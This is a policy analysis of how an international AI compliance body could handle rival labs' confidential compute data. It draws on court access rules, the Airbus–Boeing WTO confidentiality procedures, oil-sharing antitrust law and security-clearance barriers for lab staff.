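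The officials removed every company's name, but the engineer still worked out B's exact figure by subtraction. If there had been only two labs, the engineer would have needed only the total. An outsider who saw the same total would learn much less about B, because they wouldn't know any of the figures in it.

Rounding helps only if it is drastic. If officials round the total to the nearest ten, the engineer can still place B between 40 and 50, which is probably close enough to be useful. Rounding to the nearest 50 would widen the range to between 20 and 70, but it would also make the total of little use to anyone else. Even if C publishes no exact figure, A's staff may be able to guess from its chip purchases that it used between 10 and 20 units, which again puts B between 40 and 50. They can learn more from a second total. If the next one is 120 and A's own use has not changed, A's rivals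 have added 20 units between them, and one may have begun a large training run.

Before publishing a total, statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to check whether the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure too closely from it. In the example, the second-largest contributor is A. Without C's figure, A knows only that B used at most 60 units, a third more than the true number. An agency that required a margin of 15 percent would publish the total, but C could then remove the protection by announcing its own figure. Cryptography doesn't solve the problem either. It would let the labs calculate the total jointly without showing anyone their separate figures, but A could still subtract its own 40 from the total.

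Officials could tell the panel only whether each lab had stayed under an agreed limit. That would reveal less, but if another government disputed a lab's declaration, someone would have to read that lab's records.

### Who may see a competitor's secrets

American courts face this problem when a case depends on companies' private data. The leading test for who may read a competitor's files comes from a 1984 dispute over steel imports, in which U.S. Steel wanted its staff lawyers to see confidential information from foreign exporters. The trial judge gave access to outside lawyers but not to U.S. Steel's employees. He thought employees were more likely to disclose something by accident, and he assumed they would eventually move to other jobs in the company. He did not, however, doubt their integrity, and he accepted that they took no part in competitive decisions.

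The federal appeals court rejected that reasoning. Chief Judge Markey (1984), in *U.S. Steel Corporation v. United States*, pointed out that some outside lawyers have long and close relationships with their clients and even sit on their boards. A court therefore has to look at what each lawyer does for the company. If a staff lawyer is involved in "competitive decisionmaking", the company may have to hire an outside lawyer or go without access. A footnote defines the phrase as advising on or taking part in decisions, such as those on pricing or product design, that the company makes in light of similar information about a competitor.

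A person's role in competitive decisions matters more than their job title. In Matsushita v. United States (1991), the same appeals court approved access for the general counsel of Tandy, an electronics retailer, because he took no part in such decisions. The GSBCA, a federal board that heard disputes over government contracts, relied on that case to reject the argument that anyone who gives a company legal advice should be denied access. In a 2006 guide to contract protests, GAO let paralegals and clerical staff see protected material only if they, too, were not involved in competitive decision-making.

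The courts developed the test for lawyers, so applying it to lab staff involves some guesswork. A research engineer who helps design lab A's next model would almost certainly fail, however honest they are. Choosing how large a model to train is product design, and the engineer would find it hard to make that choice as if they didn't know B's figure.

A safety evaluator is harder to judge. Someone who runs a fixed set of tests on finished models and reports the scores might pass. Someone who also advises on whether to release a model next month or wait for more testing would probably fail if the lab takes its rivals' release dates into account. At a small company one person may do both, so officials would need to ask what the evaluator does in an ordinary week, since they would learn little from the job description.

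The lab's security officer has the best chance of passing, because guarding buildings and networks seldom involves decisions about products. That could change if the officer also advises on which data centres to rent. But the officer is also the least likely of the three to know whether B counted its computing power correctly.

An outside expert doesn't automatically qualify. A professor who advises lab A on model design two days a month is in much the same position as an outside lawyer who sits on a client's board. A former lab employee with no remaining shares or consulting work would be a better choice.

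So the test tends to admit people who know less about the disputed subject. It is also slow, because someone must examine each candidate. Judge Nichols, who dissented in the U.S. Steel case, expected such inquiries to make lawsuits longer and more expensive. The Trade Commission barred all companies' staff lawyers from access in its own proceedings, and the court left that ban in place, noting that an agency has its own tasks and deadlines. A government preparing for a session in three days has an even better reason for a flat rule.

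Nichols's other objection applies directly to treaty work. The exporters who had supplied the information were willing to let outside lawyers see it, but not U.S. Steel's employees. He warned that if the exporters thought the procedure unfair, they could stop cooperating and ask their own governments to retaliate against American trade. He suggested that the court could appoint an expert whom both sides trusted. The expert would read the documents and report what they meant without revealing business secrets.

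### Airbus and Boeing at the World Trade Organization

Governments have argued over rival companies' secrets in the long dispute about subsidies for large aircraft. The United States opened a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 6 October 2004 over European aid to Airbus, including government finance for new models, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*. The European side began its own case over American aid to Boeing on 27 June 2005, according to USTR. Only governments were parties, but much of the evidence about prices, costs and lost sales came from the two companies.

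After the United States won the main part of its case, a second panel examined whether the Europeans had complied with the ruling. The WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* includes the full text of that panel's confidentiality procedures of July 2012. The panel later described them as the most stringent in the history of WTO disputes.

The procedures divided protected business information into two tiers. The lower tier, business confidential information, covered unpublished facts whose release could harm the company they came from. The upper tier, highly sensitive business information, covered facts whose release could cause "exceptional harm". These included actual aircraft prices, material from sales campaigns, business plans and production costs. Each government had to put such facts in the upper tier whether they concerned Airbus or Boeing.

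Some useful information could not go in the upper tier. A government could submit price movements as an index, with a base year set at 100, which counted only as confidential. General legal conclusions, such as a finding that one producer had undercut another's prices, were not protected at all. This made it possible to use the figures without publishing them. An AI agreement could similarly release a finding that a run stayed under the limit while keeping the measurements secret.

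#### Who could read the files

Each side could approve up to 30 government employees and 20 outside advisers to see the other's highly sensitive information. Outside advisers could not be employees, officers or agents of aircraft makers, their suppliers, or airlines. They also had to be bound by an enforceable professional code that protected confidences, or work for another adviser who was bound by one and took responsibility for them.

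The ban had a large exception for outside lawyers who represented Airbus or Boeing in the dispute and for consultants those lawyers hired, none of whom counted as the company's agents. Boeing's outside lawyer could study Airbus's prices, although a Boeing employee could not. The lawyer was supposed to use them only for the dispute and never reveal them to the client. The trial judge in the U.S. Steel case drew the same distinction. Its weakness, as Markey pointed out, is that an outside lawyer may be very close to the client.

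Company employees could still help with their own company's information, because the procedures did not restrict how a government handled data from its own side. European officials could ask an Airbus engineer to explain an Airbus cost estimate. But the engineer could not attend the panel's main meeting in April 2013, because the panel admitted only approved members of the delegations. When a speaker was about to mention highly sensitive information, anyone without approval for that tier had to leave. The panel filmed the opening statements to show the public later, and the camera crew left whenever a speaker turned to protected information of either kind.

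Six other governments, including Brazil, Canada and China, took part as third parties. None could see the upper tier, and each could send at most five people to read the lower one. Brazil and Canada had their own aircraft makers, Embraer and Bombardier.

This text bars industry employees in its definition of an outside adviser, but it defines a government representative simply as "an employee of a Party". A lab engineer serving as a special government employee might therefore qualify as a representative and keep a job at the lab. An AI agreement that copied this text should correct that gap.

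#### Locked rooms and coloured paper

The Americans and their advisers could read Airbus's most sensitive figures in a locked room at the European Union's delegation in Washington, open from nine to five on working days. Boeing's were in a similar room at the American mission in Brussels, so each government's own staff looked after its company's secrets on the other's territory. The WTO in Geneva held another copy of each side's files.

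Visitors read the files on computers with no network connection. One permitted type was a sealed laptop that could search and print the documents but not edit them. Visitors could not bring in phones or other recording devices, and a log showed what each person had read. Printouts were on distinctively coloured paper and had to stay in a safe or be destroyed at the end of the working session. Visitors could take away handwritten notes or combined figures, for use only in the dispute. At the end, the computers' drives were to be destroyed.

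When a government used highly sensitive facts in an argument, it put them in a separate appendix on a read-only disc. It also had to write a redacted version that a reader could reasonably understand. The panel could base its conclusions on the secret material but could not print it. In the report on Boeing's subsidies in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2019*, three asterisks replace confidential facts, and HSBI in double brackets replaces highly sensitive ones.

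The system worked well enough for the two sides to keep it. According to the WTO's *Conditional Tax Incentives for Large Civil Aircraft*, a panel on tax incentives for Boeing adopted much the same tiers in January 2016, with the same bar on industry employees and the same exception for the makers' outside lawyers. The panel also added a second reading room for each side's files, in the capital of the government that submitted them.

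#### Did the rules hamper either side's case?

Both sides said the handling of secret information had made it harder to argue their case. In May 2013, the European Union complained that the United States had delivered only one of the two discs the rules required, so EU lawyers in Geneva and Brussels could not both work on the appendix. Other American exhibits reached the Brussels reading room four days late, partly because of a holiday, and the complete version of an expert report was 11 days late. The European Union wanted the panel to reject the material.

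The panel agreed that the delays could harm the European side, but it saw no sign that they were deliberate. It gave the European Union 14 more days to comment. The Americans had to file their comments with the panel on the original date, and the Europeans received them only when the extension ended. The remedy was fair, but few incident talks could be delayed two weeks because of a missing disc.

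The United States complained that the European Union had blacked out information even in the most protected versions of its documents, and said that some of the redactions kept it from responding fully. The European Union was relying on Airbus's business case for the new A350XWB aircraft to show that the project would have gone ahead without subsidies. The panel asked for the missing material, and the European Union asked for stricter secrecy before it would answer. In September 2013 the European Union agreed to supply everything except certain cost and revenue figures, which it withheld despite safeguards that included locked rooms and sealed laptops. The panel let it leave those figures out but reserved the right to ask for them again.

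The United States was also accused of breaking the rules in two ways. It admitted sending confidential material by an unapproved email method, a clerical mistake like those in the Trade Commission's breach reports. The more serious allegation concerned Chetan Sanghvi, an economist whom the United States had named as an approved person on 15 May 2013. His report, dated six days later, referred to two protected European exhibits, and the European Union argued that he must have seen them before he was approved. The United States replied that it had hired him in late April and that he had done much of the work from versions without the secret parts. The panel accepted this explanation.

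It may well have been right, but its ruling rested largely on the accused side's explanation. Between them, the two governments had approved more than 150 people for a case with about 1,100 exhibits. None of these rulings found that either Airbus's or Boeing's secrets had reached the other company. That is mildly reassuring, though such a leak would be hard to detect.

In the aircraft cases, a panel could settle arguments about the rules. An AI compliance commission has no judge, so the parties would have to agree on one in advance, or at least on who decides what a company may black out.

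### Antitrust risk when rivals meet

Bringing rival labs together also creates an antitrust risk, even if none of them hears protected information. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Neither an official's presence nor a seat on a trade committee gives them a general exemption. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co. (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and gone along with their plan to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had laid down for approving such plans.

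Suppose officials ask companies A, B and C how soon each could comply with a limit on training runs. A says it can wait until June if the others do, and B and C nod. The three may now have agreed to delay competing products. The reported American proposal that labs "police themselves" would carry a greater risk, because the companies would be setting limits on one another's work.

Congress dealt with a similar problem after the oil crisis of 1973–74. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which Western governments set up in response, planned to share oil among its members during severe shortages. It relied heavily on oil companies to design and test these plans, and might need their help to carry them out. The Federal Register (1998) explains that helping the IEA could expose the companies to antitrust and breach-of-contract claims under American law. A company that diverted a cargo from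 a customer in Texas to a refinery in Italy might face both.

In 1975 Congress gave the companies a limited legal defence in return for close supervision. *International voluntary agreements* (U.S. Code, title 42, section 6272) sets the conditions. A regular, full-time federal employee must attend every meeting to develop or carry out an agreement under the law, and a federal employee must normally call and chair it. The Attorney General, the Federal Trade Commission and congressional committees get advance notice and an agenda, and the public usually does too.

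Someone must keep a full record of each meeting, with a word-for-word transcript where practicable. The same duty covers communications between the companies outside meetings when they concern the agreement. This addresses the worry that the real bargaining will happen away from supervision. Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission officials can see the records, and Congress can obtain any required transcript within 14 days.

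The two antitrust agencies take part from the beginning and monitor what follows. The FTC lists this role among its legal duties. The Attorney General must approve an agreement before the companies carry it out, and can later change or revoke it. The companies normally submit it 20 days in advance, though officials can shorten this in an emergency.

A company that is sued can use the defence only if it followed these rules. It must also prove that it acted while developing an agreement, or that an approved agreement specified or reasonably contemplated what it did. The defence fails if the person suing proves that the company's purpose was to injure competition. The protection for sharing out oil internationally applies only during a declared emergency, which lasts up to 90 days unless the president starts another period. A separate defence covers contracts that a company broke mainly because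 it was carrying out an approved plan in an emergency.

There seems to be no equivalent law for AI labs. The nearest is probably the Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements, which the government used in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary Agreements and Plans of Action For Preparedness Programs* (2023) limits the Act's defence to one subsection. Congress wrote the section for defence preparedness and expanding supply, so an agreement to limit AI training would fit it awkwardly.

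The oil rules would be a sensible starting point for a new law, but they would need one adjustment, because a transcript that Congress can read would conflict with a compliance commission's privacy rule if it repeated what the other government had said. The oil law partly allows for this. Meetings of the IEA's own bodies need not be open to the public or chaired by an American official, and the president may close other meetings to protect foreign policy interests. An AI law could go further and hold the labs' joint meetings in the United States, where officials would ask about measurement without revealing anything the other government had said in confidence.

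### One disputed training run

Suppose the agreement in the example limits any single training run to 50 units, and the 45 units lab B declared were all for one run. China says the run used 55. The file contains B's logs, electricity records and chip details, as well as figures from A and C showing how much computing similar chips normally deliver. Combining the competitive decision-making test with the aircraft rules gives the following arrangement for the American side.

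| Person | Sees the file? | Attends | May speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of lab A | No | Only general meetings on how to measure training runs, held before officials open the file | About general methods, to American officials |
| Staff of lab B | Only B's own records | The review of B's records, but not the comparison with A and C or the discussion of American strategy; can wait near the closed session | To explain B's records to officials; in the closed session only if the head of delegation calls them in for a particular question |
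| Independent expert | The whole technical file, in a secure room | The full technical review and the technical part of the closed session | To advise officials, and on approved points in the closed session |
| Government official | Everything the task requires | Every part | For the United States |

Staff of lab C would be in the same position as staff of lab A. Anyone who sees classified evidence would still need a clearance, a requirement the table does not cover.

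The timing of the meetings matters because a technical question can reveal its subject, as the trade advisers' hypothetical questions could. If China complains and officials ask A that week how to count an interrupted run, A can guess that B or C has had one. Officials could avoid this by asking every lab a long list of measurement questions once a year, when no dispute is open, though the answers would be a little out of date when needed.

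Lab B's engineers would then explain their logs to officials and the expert. They know which entries are routine, and only they can explain why the run paused. They would have to leave before the expert compares B's chips with A's, because the comparison figures are A's secrets. The expert would then return to them with questions that don't reveal those figures, such as whether half of B's chips were idle for part of the run.

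The expert may conclude that the run used 45 units, as B declared. The official could tell the Chinese delegation only that it used under 50. If that finding became public, A would still learn something, because it knew from the original total of 100 only that B had used no more than 60. But if C has already published its figure of 15, A can already work out B's figure and learns nothing new.

China might not accept an assurance without evidence. But because China has AI companies that compete with all three labs, giving its officials B's records could harm B more than giving them to A. A reading room on the aircraft model would let the officials inspect selected records at an American embassy without taking copies, though they could leave with notes. B could also separate the logs that show how much computing it used, which are the only ones relevant to the limit, from those that show what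 it was training and how.

The U.S. Code's *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency*, a companion provision to the oil law, covers sending company data abroad. Trade secrets and commercial data normally have to be combined first so that, as far as feasible, the IEA cannot identify the company behind them. Combining data would hardly hide a lab's identity when there are only three labs and one is under suspicion. The provision makes exceptions for oil-sharing data in an emergency and for cases where the president certifies that the IEA will protect the data. The second exception lapses if the president finds that other member countries are not sending their own information. A company that expects to be harmed can ask the president to change the procedures, and the president can stop a transfer that would damage competition or national security. An AI law could give B the same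 right to object before its records went to Beijing, and could make the transfer depend on China opening a comparable file on a Chinese lab.

Much depends on the independent expert, who reads nearly everything and must be acceptable to the government and the labs. Each lab would have good reason to ask about the expert's past employers, shares and consulting work. B might also object just to gain time. The aircraft rules let a government object to the other side's outside adviser over a conflict of interest, and gave the panel ten working days to decide. An AI delegation would do better to settle such objections once a year for a short list of experts, before anyone knows whose training run the experts will have to judge.

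## Could AI lab staff get access, and keep it?

Lab B's engineers could explain their own logs to American officials without a clearance. They would need one before the officials could show them an intercepted message about why China thought the run was too large. At least one leading lab now employs people who might be allowed to read such a message.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks. It promised in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to send engineers with clearances to help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Those researchers study whether a model does what people intend, so a delegation would want to question them about a model that had broken into a hospital's computers.

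OpenAI did not say how many of its staff hold clearances, but its job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist* suggests more than a few do. The advertisement describes an Industrial Security team in San Francisco and Washington with a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance checks, briefings and visit requests. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility and access to specially protected intelligence.

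### Cleared people, cleared companies and approved products

A report that a lab has been "cleared" may mean that some employees have personnel clearances, that the company has a facility clearance, or that officials are allowed to run its model on a secret network. None of these guarantees the others.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, the usual name for networks above Secret. The announcement is about products and does not mention staff clearances. Senator Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information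 about the contracts' safeguards.

An AI model can run on a classified network that its developer's staff are not allowed to access. Anthropic's Claude became available on classified networks in late 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon's cloud. The table shows what is publicly known or can reasonably be inferred about five companies.

| Company | Staff with clearances | Facility clearance | Product on classified networks |
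|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, number not public | Not announced, but likely | Yes, under its own 2026 agreement |
| Google | Very likely, to run its classified cloud | Very likely | Cloud approved for Top Secret work in 2024; on the May 2026 list |
| Microsoft | Very likely, after decades of defence work | Very likely | OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud from 2024; on the May 2026 list |
| xAI | Little public evidence | Very likely for its owner, SpaceX, which launches military satellites | Agreement for its Grok model by February 2026; on the May list through SpaceX |
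| Anthropic | Little public evidence | Unclear | Claude from 2024, through partners; not on the May 2026 list |

The gaps prove little, because a cleared company is not allowed to use its clearance in advertising. But OpenAI's job advertisement describes a specialist who keeps records in NISS, the government's system for overseeing cleared companies, and supports the self-inspections those companies must carry out.

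If a delegation's only cleared lab employee works in sales or security, that person could repeat an engineer's explanation but not judge it. Microsoft had a similar problem. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped the company maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers could not access the systems directly, so "digital escorts" in the United States entered commands for them. The escorts often had clearances but little technical training, and some could not tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report.

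### How many researchers are not citizens

Citizenship is probably the hardest obstacle to remove, because only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance. No one seems to have published the share of senior lab researchers who are not citizens, but several related figures suggest it is large.

When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers, all of them immigrants and seven of them born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that about 38 percent of leading researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 top Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American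 institutions, 41 of them in companies.

According to Lawfare, roughly 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers are foreign-born. The Institute for Progress's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) reports that immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of top AI start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

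Birthplace figures overstate the problem, since many immigrants become citizens. The figures for students are more worrying. According to Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, foreigners make up 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI and related subjects at American universities. A student who stays must normally get permanent residence and then wait five years to apply for citizenship, and applicants born in India or China may wait many years for permanent residence alone. Somebody who arrived for a doctorate in 2016 could now be a leading expert on training runs and still be years away from a clearance.

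Even for US citizens, investigators consider close relatives abroad, and the judges who hear contractors' clearance appeals put a heavy burden on applicants with family in China. The government has a real reason for this, because Chinese officials could threaten a parent in Shanghai to put pressure on an engineer in San Francisco. But the burden would make clearance harder to get for some of the people best able to understand the Chinese delegation. Google has another problem because much of its leading research takes place in London, where British staff may qualify for British clearances but not American ones.

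### The June 2026 order and foreign employees

Foreign researchers can lose access to their own company's models as well as to government secrets. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using them, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

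The government's later letters confirm that the restriction applied to the company's own foreign staff. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A second letter, dated 30 June, lifted the requirement for both models (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). It expressly covered "deemed exports", which occur when someone gives controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The company's foreign staff therefore needed a licence for Mythos 5 for two weeks and for Fable 5 for 18 days.

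The two sides disagree about the reason. The administration said Amazon had warned of a way to get around the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic did not take the warning seriously. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. DW reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including proactive work on security risks.

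An order like this could disrupt a delegation even if all its papers were unclassified. Suppose a British engineer at the lab is rerunning the model to find out how it entered the hospital network. If the order arrives that evening, the engineer has to stop, and the delegation needs a citizen who can take over the test by morning.

### Foreign investors

Foreign investment looks like a smaller problem, at least at the labs based in the United States. A company that applies for a facility clearance must declare any foreign holder of 5 percent or more of a class of its shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. It also took part in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, which raised $110 billion at a $730 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). Singapore's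 sovereign fund, GIC, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round the same month. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

These are minority stakes. If the investors cannot appoint a director, the mildest ownership remedy, a board resolution, may be enough. Officials might worry more about the Gulf funds, because Gulf governments also do business with Chinese technology companies. Even so, a board can limit an investor's influence within weeks, but it cannot change an engineer's citizenship.

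### Eight months for a clearance

A first Top Secret clearance for contractor staff took 243 days on average, and a Secret one took 197, according to the latest official figures. DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, presented the figures for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, and ClearanceJobs published the breakdown.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
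| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

An engineer who began the process on 5 December 2026 and waited the average time would get a Top Secret clearance on 5 August 2027. Faster background checks would remove only part of that wait. DCSA says AI can cut the checks from months to hours, but even if the investigation took no time, the average would still be 146 days, because officials now take longer to decide a case than to investigate it.

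The figures cover all cases, while older statistics left out the slowest tenth, so a comparison with earlier years would exaggerate any delay. GAO has also found the government's timeliness data unreliable. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports that GAO's auditors judged 36 of 42 sampled statistics inaccurate. Jones also noticed that the government reported 104 days for a Secret clearance in one quarter, then three months later gave 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the change.

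People can often start work sooner. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average of 24 days for preliminary decisions on high-risk posts, the group that includes Top Secret. These decisions let somebody begin a job but do not by themselves give access to classified information, although officials can also grant temporary eligibility for access. DCSA aims to complete 90 percent of its company and foreign-ownership reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork. Meeting that target would be a big improvement on the waits of a year or longer that OpenAI had complained about.

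The government continuously checks about 984,000 contractor staff against official records, and an unresolved alert can stop someone who already has a clearance from moving to a new programme. An alert about an old debt, for example, could keep an engineer off a delegation. Industry representatives told DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. The number of these cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

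A government facing an incident will therefore have to use people who already have clearances. AI lab staff are now most likely to get clearances through Pentagon contracts, so the supply of advisers depends on each lab's relations with the administration.

### Removed for a donation

Losing a seat on the delegation is the mildest form of political exclusion. In April 2005 the Bush administration removed at least four people from the American delegation to a meeting of the Inter-American Telecommunication Commission in Guatemala City. They included a consultant and telecommunications policy staff from Qualcomm, Nokia and Ibiquity, a digital radio company. All had given money to John Kerry, the Democrat who lost the presidential election the previous November.

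White House spokesman Trent Duffy told Time magazine that the administration did not want delegates "who wanted to kick this administration out of town last November", according to RCR Wireless News. The administration had some reason to want loyal representatives, since a delegation speaks for the government of the day, but these delegates were there for their knowledge of radio. Scott Harris, the former FCC official, said there were no partisan positions on wireless standards and that a political test made American delegations less persuasive.

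Nobody had to show that the delegates had given poor advice or leaked anything. Campaign donations above $200 are public and list the donor's employer, so officials could easily run the same check on lab engineers today. An engineer removed this way might keep a clearance but be no use to the delegation. Colleagues who wanted a seat would keep their politics private, and some might also become more careful about disagreeing with officials.

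### Suspended because of a colleague

Employees of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, lost their access because of what a colleague, Chris Krebs, had done in an earlier job. Krebs led the government's cybersecurity agency until November 2020, when President Trump dismissed him for saying the presidential election had been secure. He later became SentinelOne's chief intelligence and public policy officer.

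On 9 April 2025 Trump revoked any clearance Krebs held and suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne. The memorandum accused Krebs of abusing his office to censor conservative opinions and of falsely denying that the election had been rigged. It ordered a review of whether the other clearances were consistent with the national interest. It did not accuse any other SentinelOne employee of mishandling secrets.

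SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its staff had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he wanted to fight the action outside the company.

If a lab had only one cleared engineer on a delegation, the same order could end the lab's technical help overnight. The engineer could give officials the advice they wanted and still be sent home because of a speech by the chief executive or an old quarrel involving a new recruit. A lab that foresaw this might ask its other staff to keep quiet during the talks, which would extend the delegation's discipline to thousands of people outside it.

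The engineer would have some legal protection, but it would probably come too late. Under a 1960 executive order, contractor employees who lose a clearance can normally see the reasons and ask for a hearing. But courts rarely question the decision itself. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that a civil service board could not review the merits of a refusal.

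Judges have been more willing to intervene when a clearance order looks like punishment for speech. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie, including the part that suspended its lawyers' clearances. In December 2025 another judge temporarily blocked the government from cancelling the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Perkins Coie got its ruling about two months after the order, which is fast for a lawsuit but longer than most rounds of negotiation.

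### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the terms of use for Claude. The company wanted the contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as it explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Officials wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose and objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful missions to support.

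On 27 February 2026, after months of talks, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step never before taken against an American company. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its military services to another provider. He wrote that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

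Each side has a fair point. A military that relies on one model in a crisis can't let the maker withdraw it over a policy disagreement. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that Anthropic feared the Defense Department could set aside the offered restrictions whenever it thought necessary. OpenAI, which gained from the dispute, said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a risk.

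The courts have split because the government made its two designations under different laws. A federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, in a ruling that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates to 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

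The designation limits what the Pentagon may buy and is not a finding that any Anthropic employee is disloyal. But a contractor's employee needs a continuing reason to see secrets, and usually loses that reason when the contract ends. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May agreements because of the dispute, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

This could leave a delegation without the help it most needs. If the model in the Chinese hospital were Claude, only Anthropic's engineers could fully explain what it had done. The Treasury could still question them, since the designation doesn't seem to forbid conversation. It could also clear one of them as its own consultant, but that would take time and a Treasury official willing to sponsor someone from a company the Pentagon had publicly called a risk.

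The government can also put pressure on friendlier labs. The Information reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in June 2026 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of a new model, GPT-5.6. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies the lack of shared rules as the main weakness, because each lab has to negotiate alone. A lab waiting for permission to release its main product has good reason not to send an engineer who argues with officials.

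### Bringing bad news to the delegation

Suppose the United States has told China that nobody was directing the model in the hospital network. The night before the next session, a lab engineer reads the full logs and finds instructions from a person. The engineer ought to tell the head of delegation at once, even though it will embarrass the administration and perhaps the lab.

These three cases are only indirect evidence of what would happen to this engineer, because nobody in them lost access for technical advice given in private. They show that officials can remove a person, or a whole company's staff, for reasons unrelated to competence. If officials removed someone for unwelcome advice, it would also be hard for outsiders to recognise, because the advice would be secret and the official reason could be a vague reference to trust.

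The government has to keep the power to remove people quickly. A head of delegation who suspects that an engineer is passing information to the lab can't wait for a hearing. But the rules could make that power harder to misuse. A government note-taker could record the engineer's technical findings before officials decided what to do with them. An official outside the delegation could review any removal within a few days and see the written reasons. If the engineer's clearance came from the department running the talks, a contract dispute at the Pentagon would be less likely to end it. A president could override all of these safeguards, but not without other officials noticing.

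Engineers also need a way to deliver bad news that does not depend on the lab. In the hospital example, the lab's managers might prefer the official version. The agreement the lab signs before its engineer joins the delegation would have to include a promise not to punish staff for answering the government truthfully.

### The rules for Chinese engineers

An engineer from a Chinese lab would come under stricter state control. China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, effective that May. The law protects information that officials designated as affecting national security and interests, in fields including diplomacy, science and technology. A company's training logs do not automatically qualify, but an engineer who read the Chinese delegation's instructions would almost certainly be handling state secrets.

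In China, people in posts that involve state secrets need official approval to travel abroad, and officials must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security. When someone leaves such a post, the law restricts travel and new jobs for a set period, and the duty of secrecy continues afterwards. The travel rule is much tighter than in the United States, where people with clearances usually only have to report foreign trips.

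The 2024 revision also covers "work secrets", which are matters that government bodies produce or obtain in their work and that are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The closest American equivalent is controlled unclassified information, the label for sensitive but unclassified government information. A Chinese engineer who learned a work secret from officials might therefore not be allowed to repeat it. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies also need official permission before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body. It is unclear whether a compliance commission would count as such a body, so a cautious lab would ask before handing over its logs.

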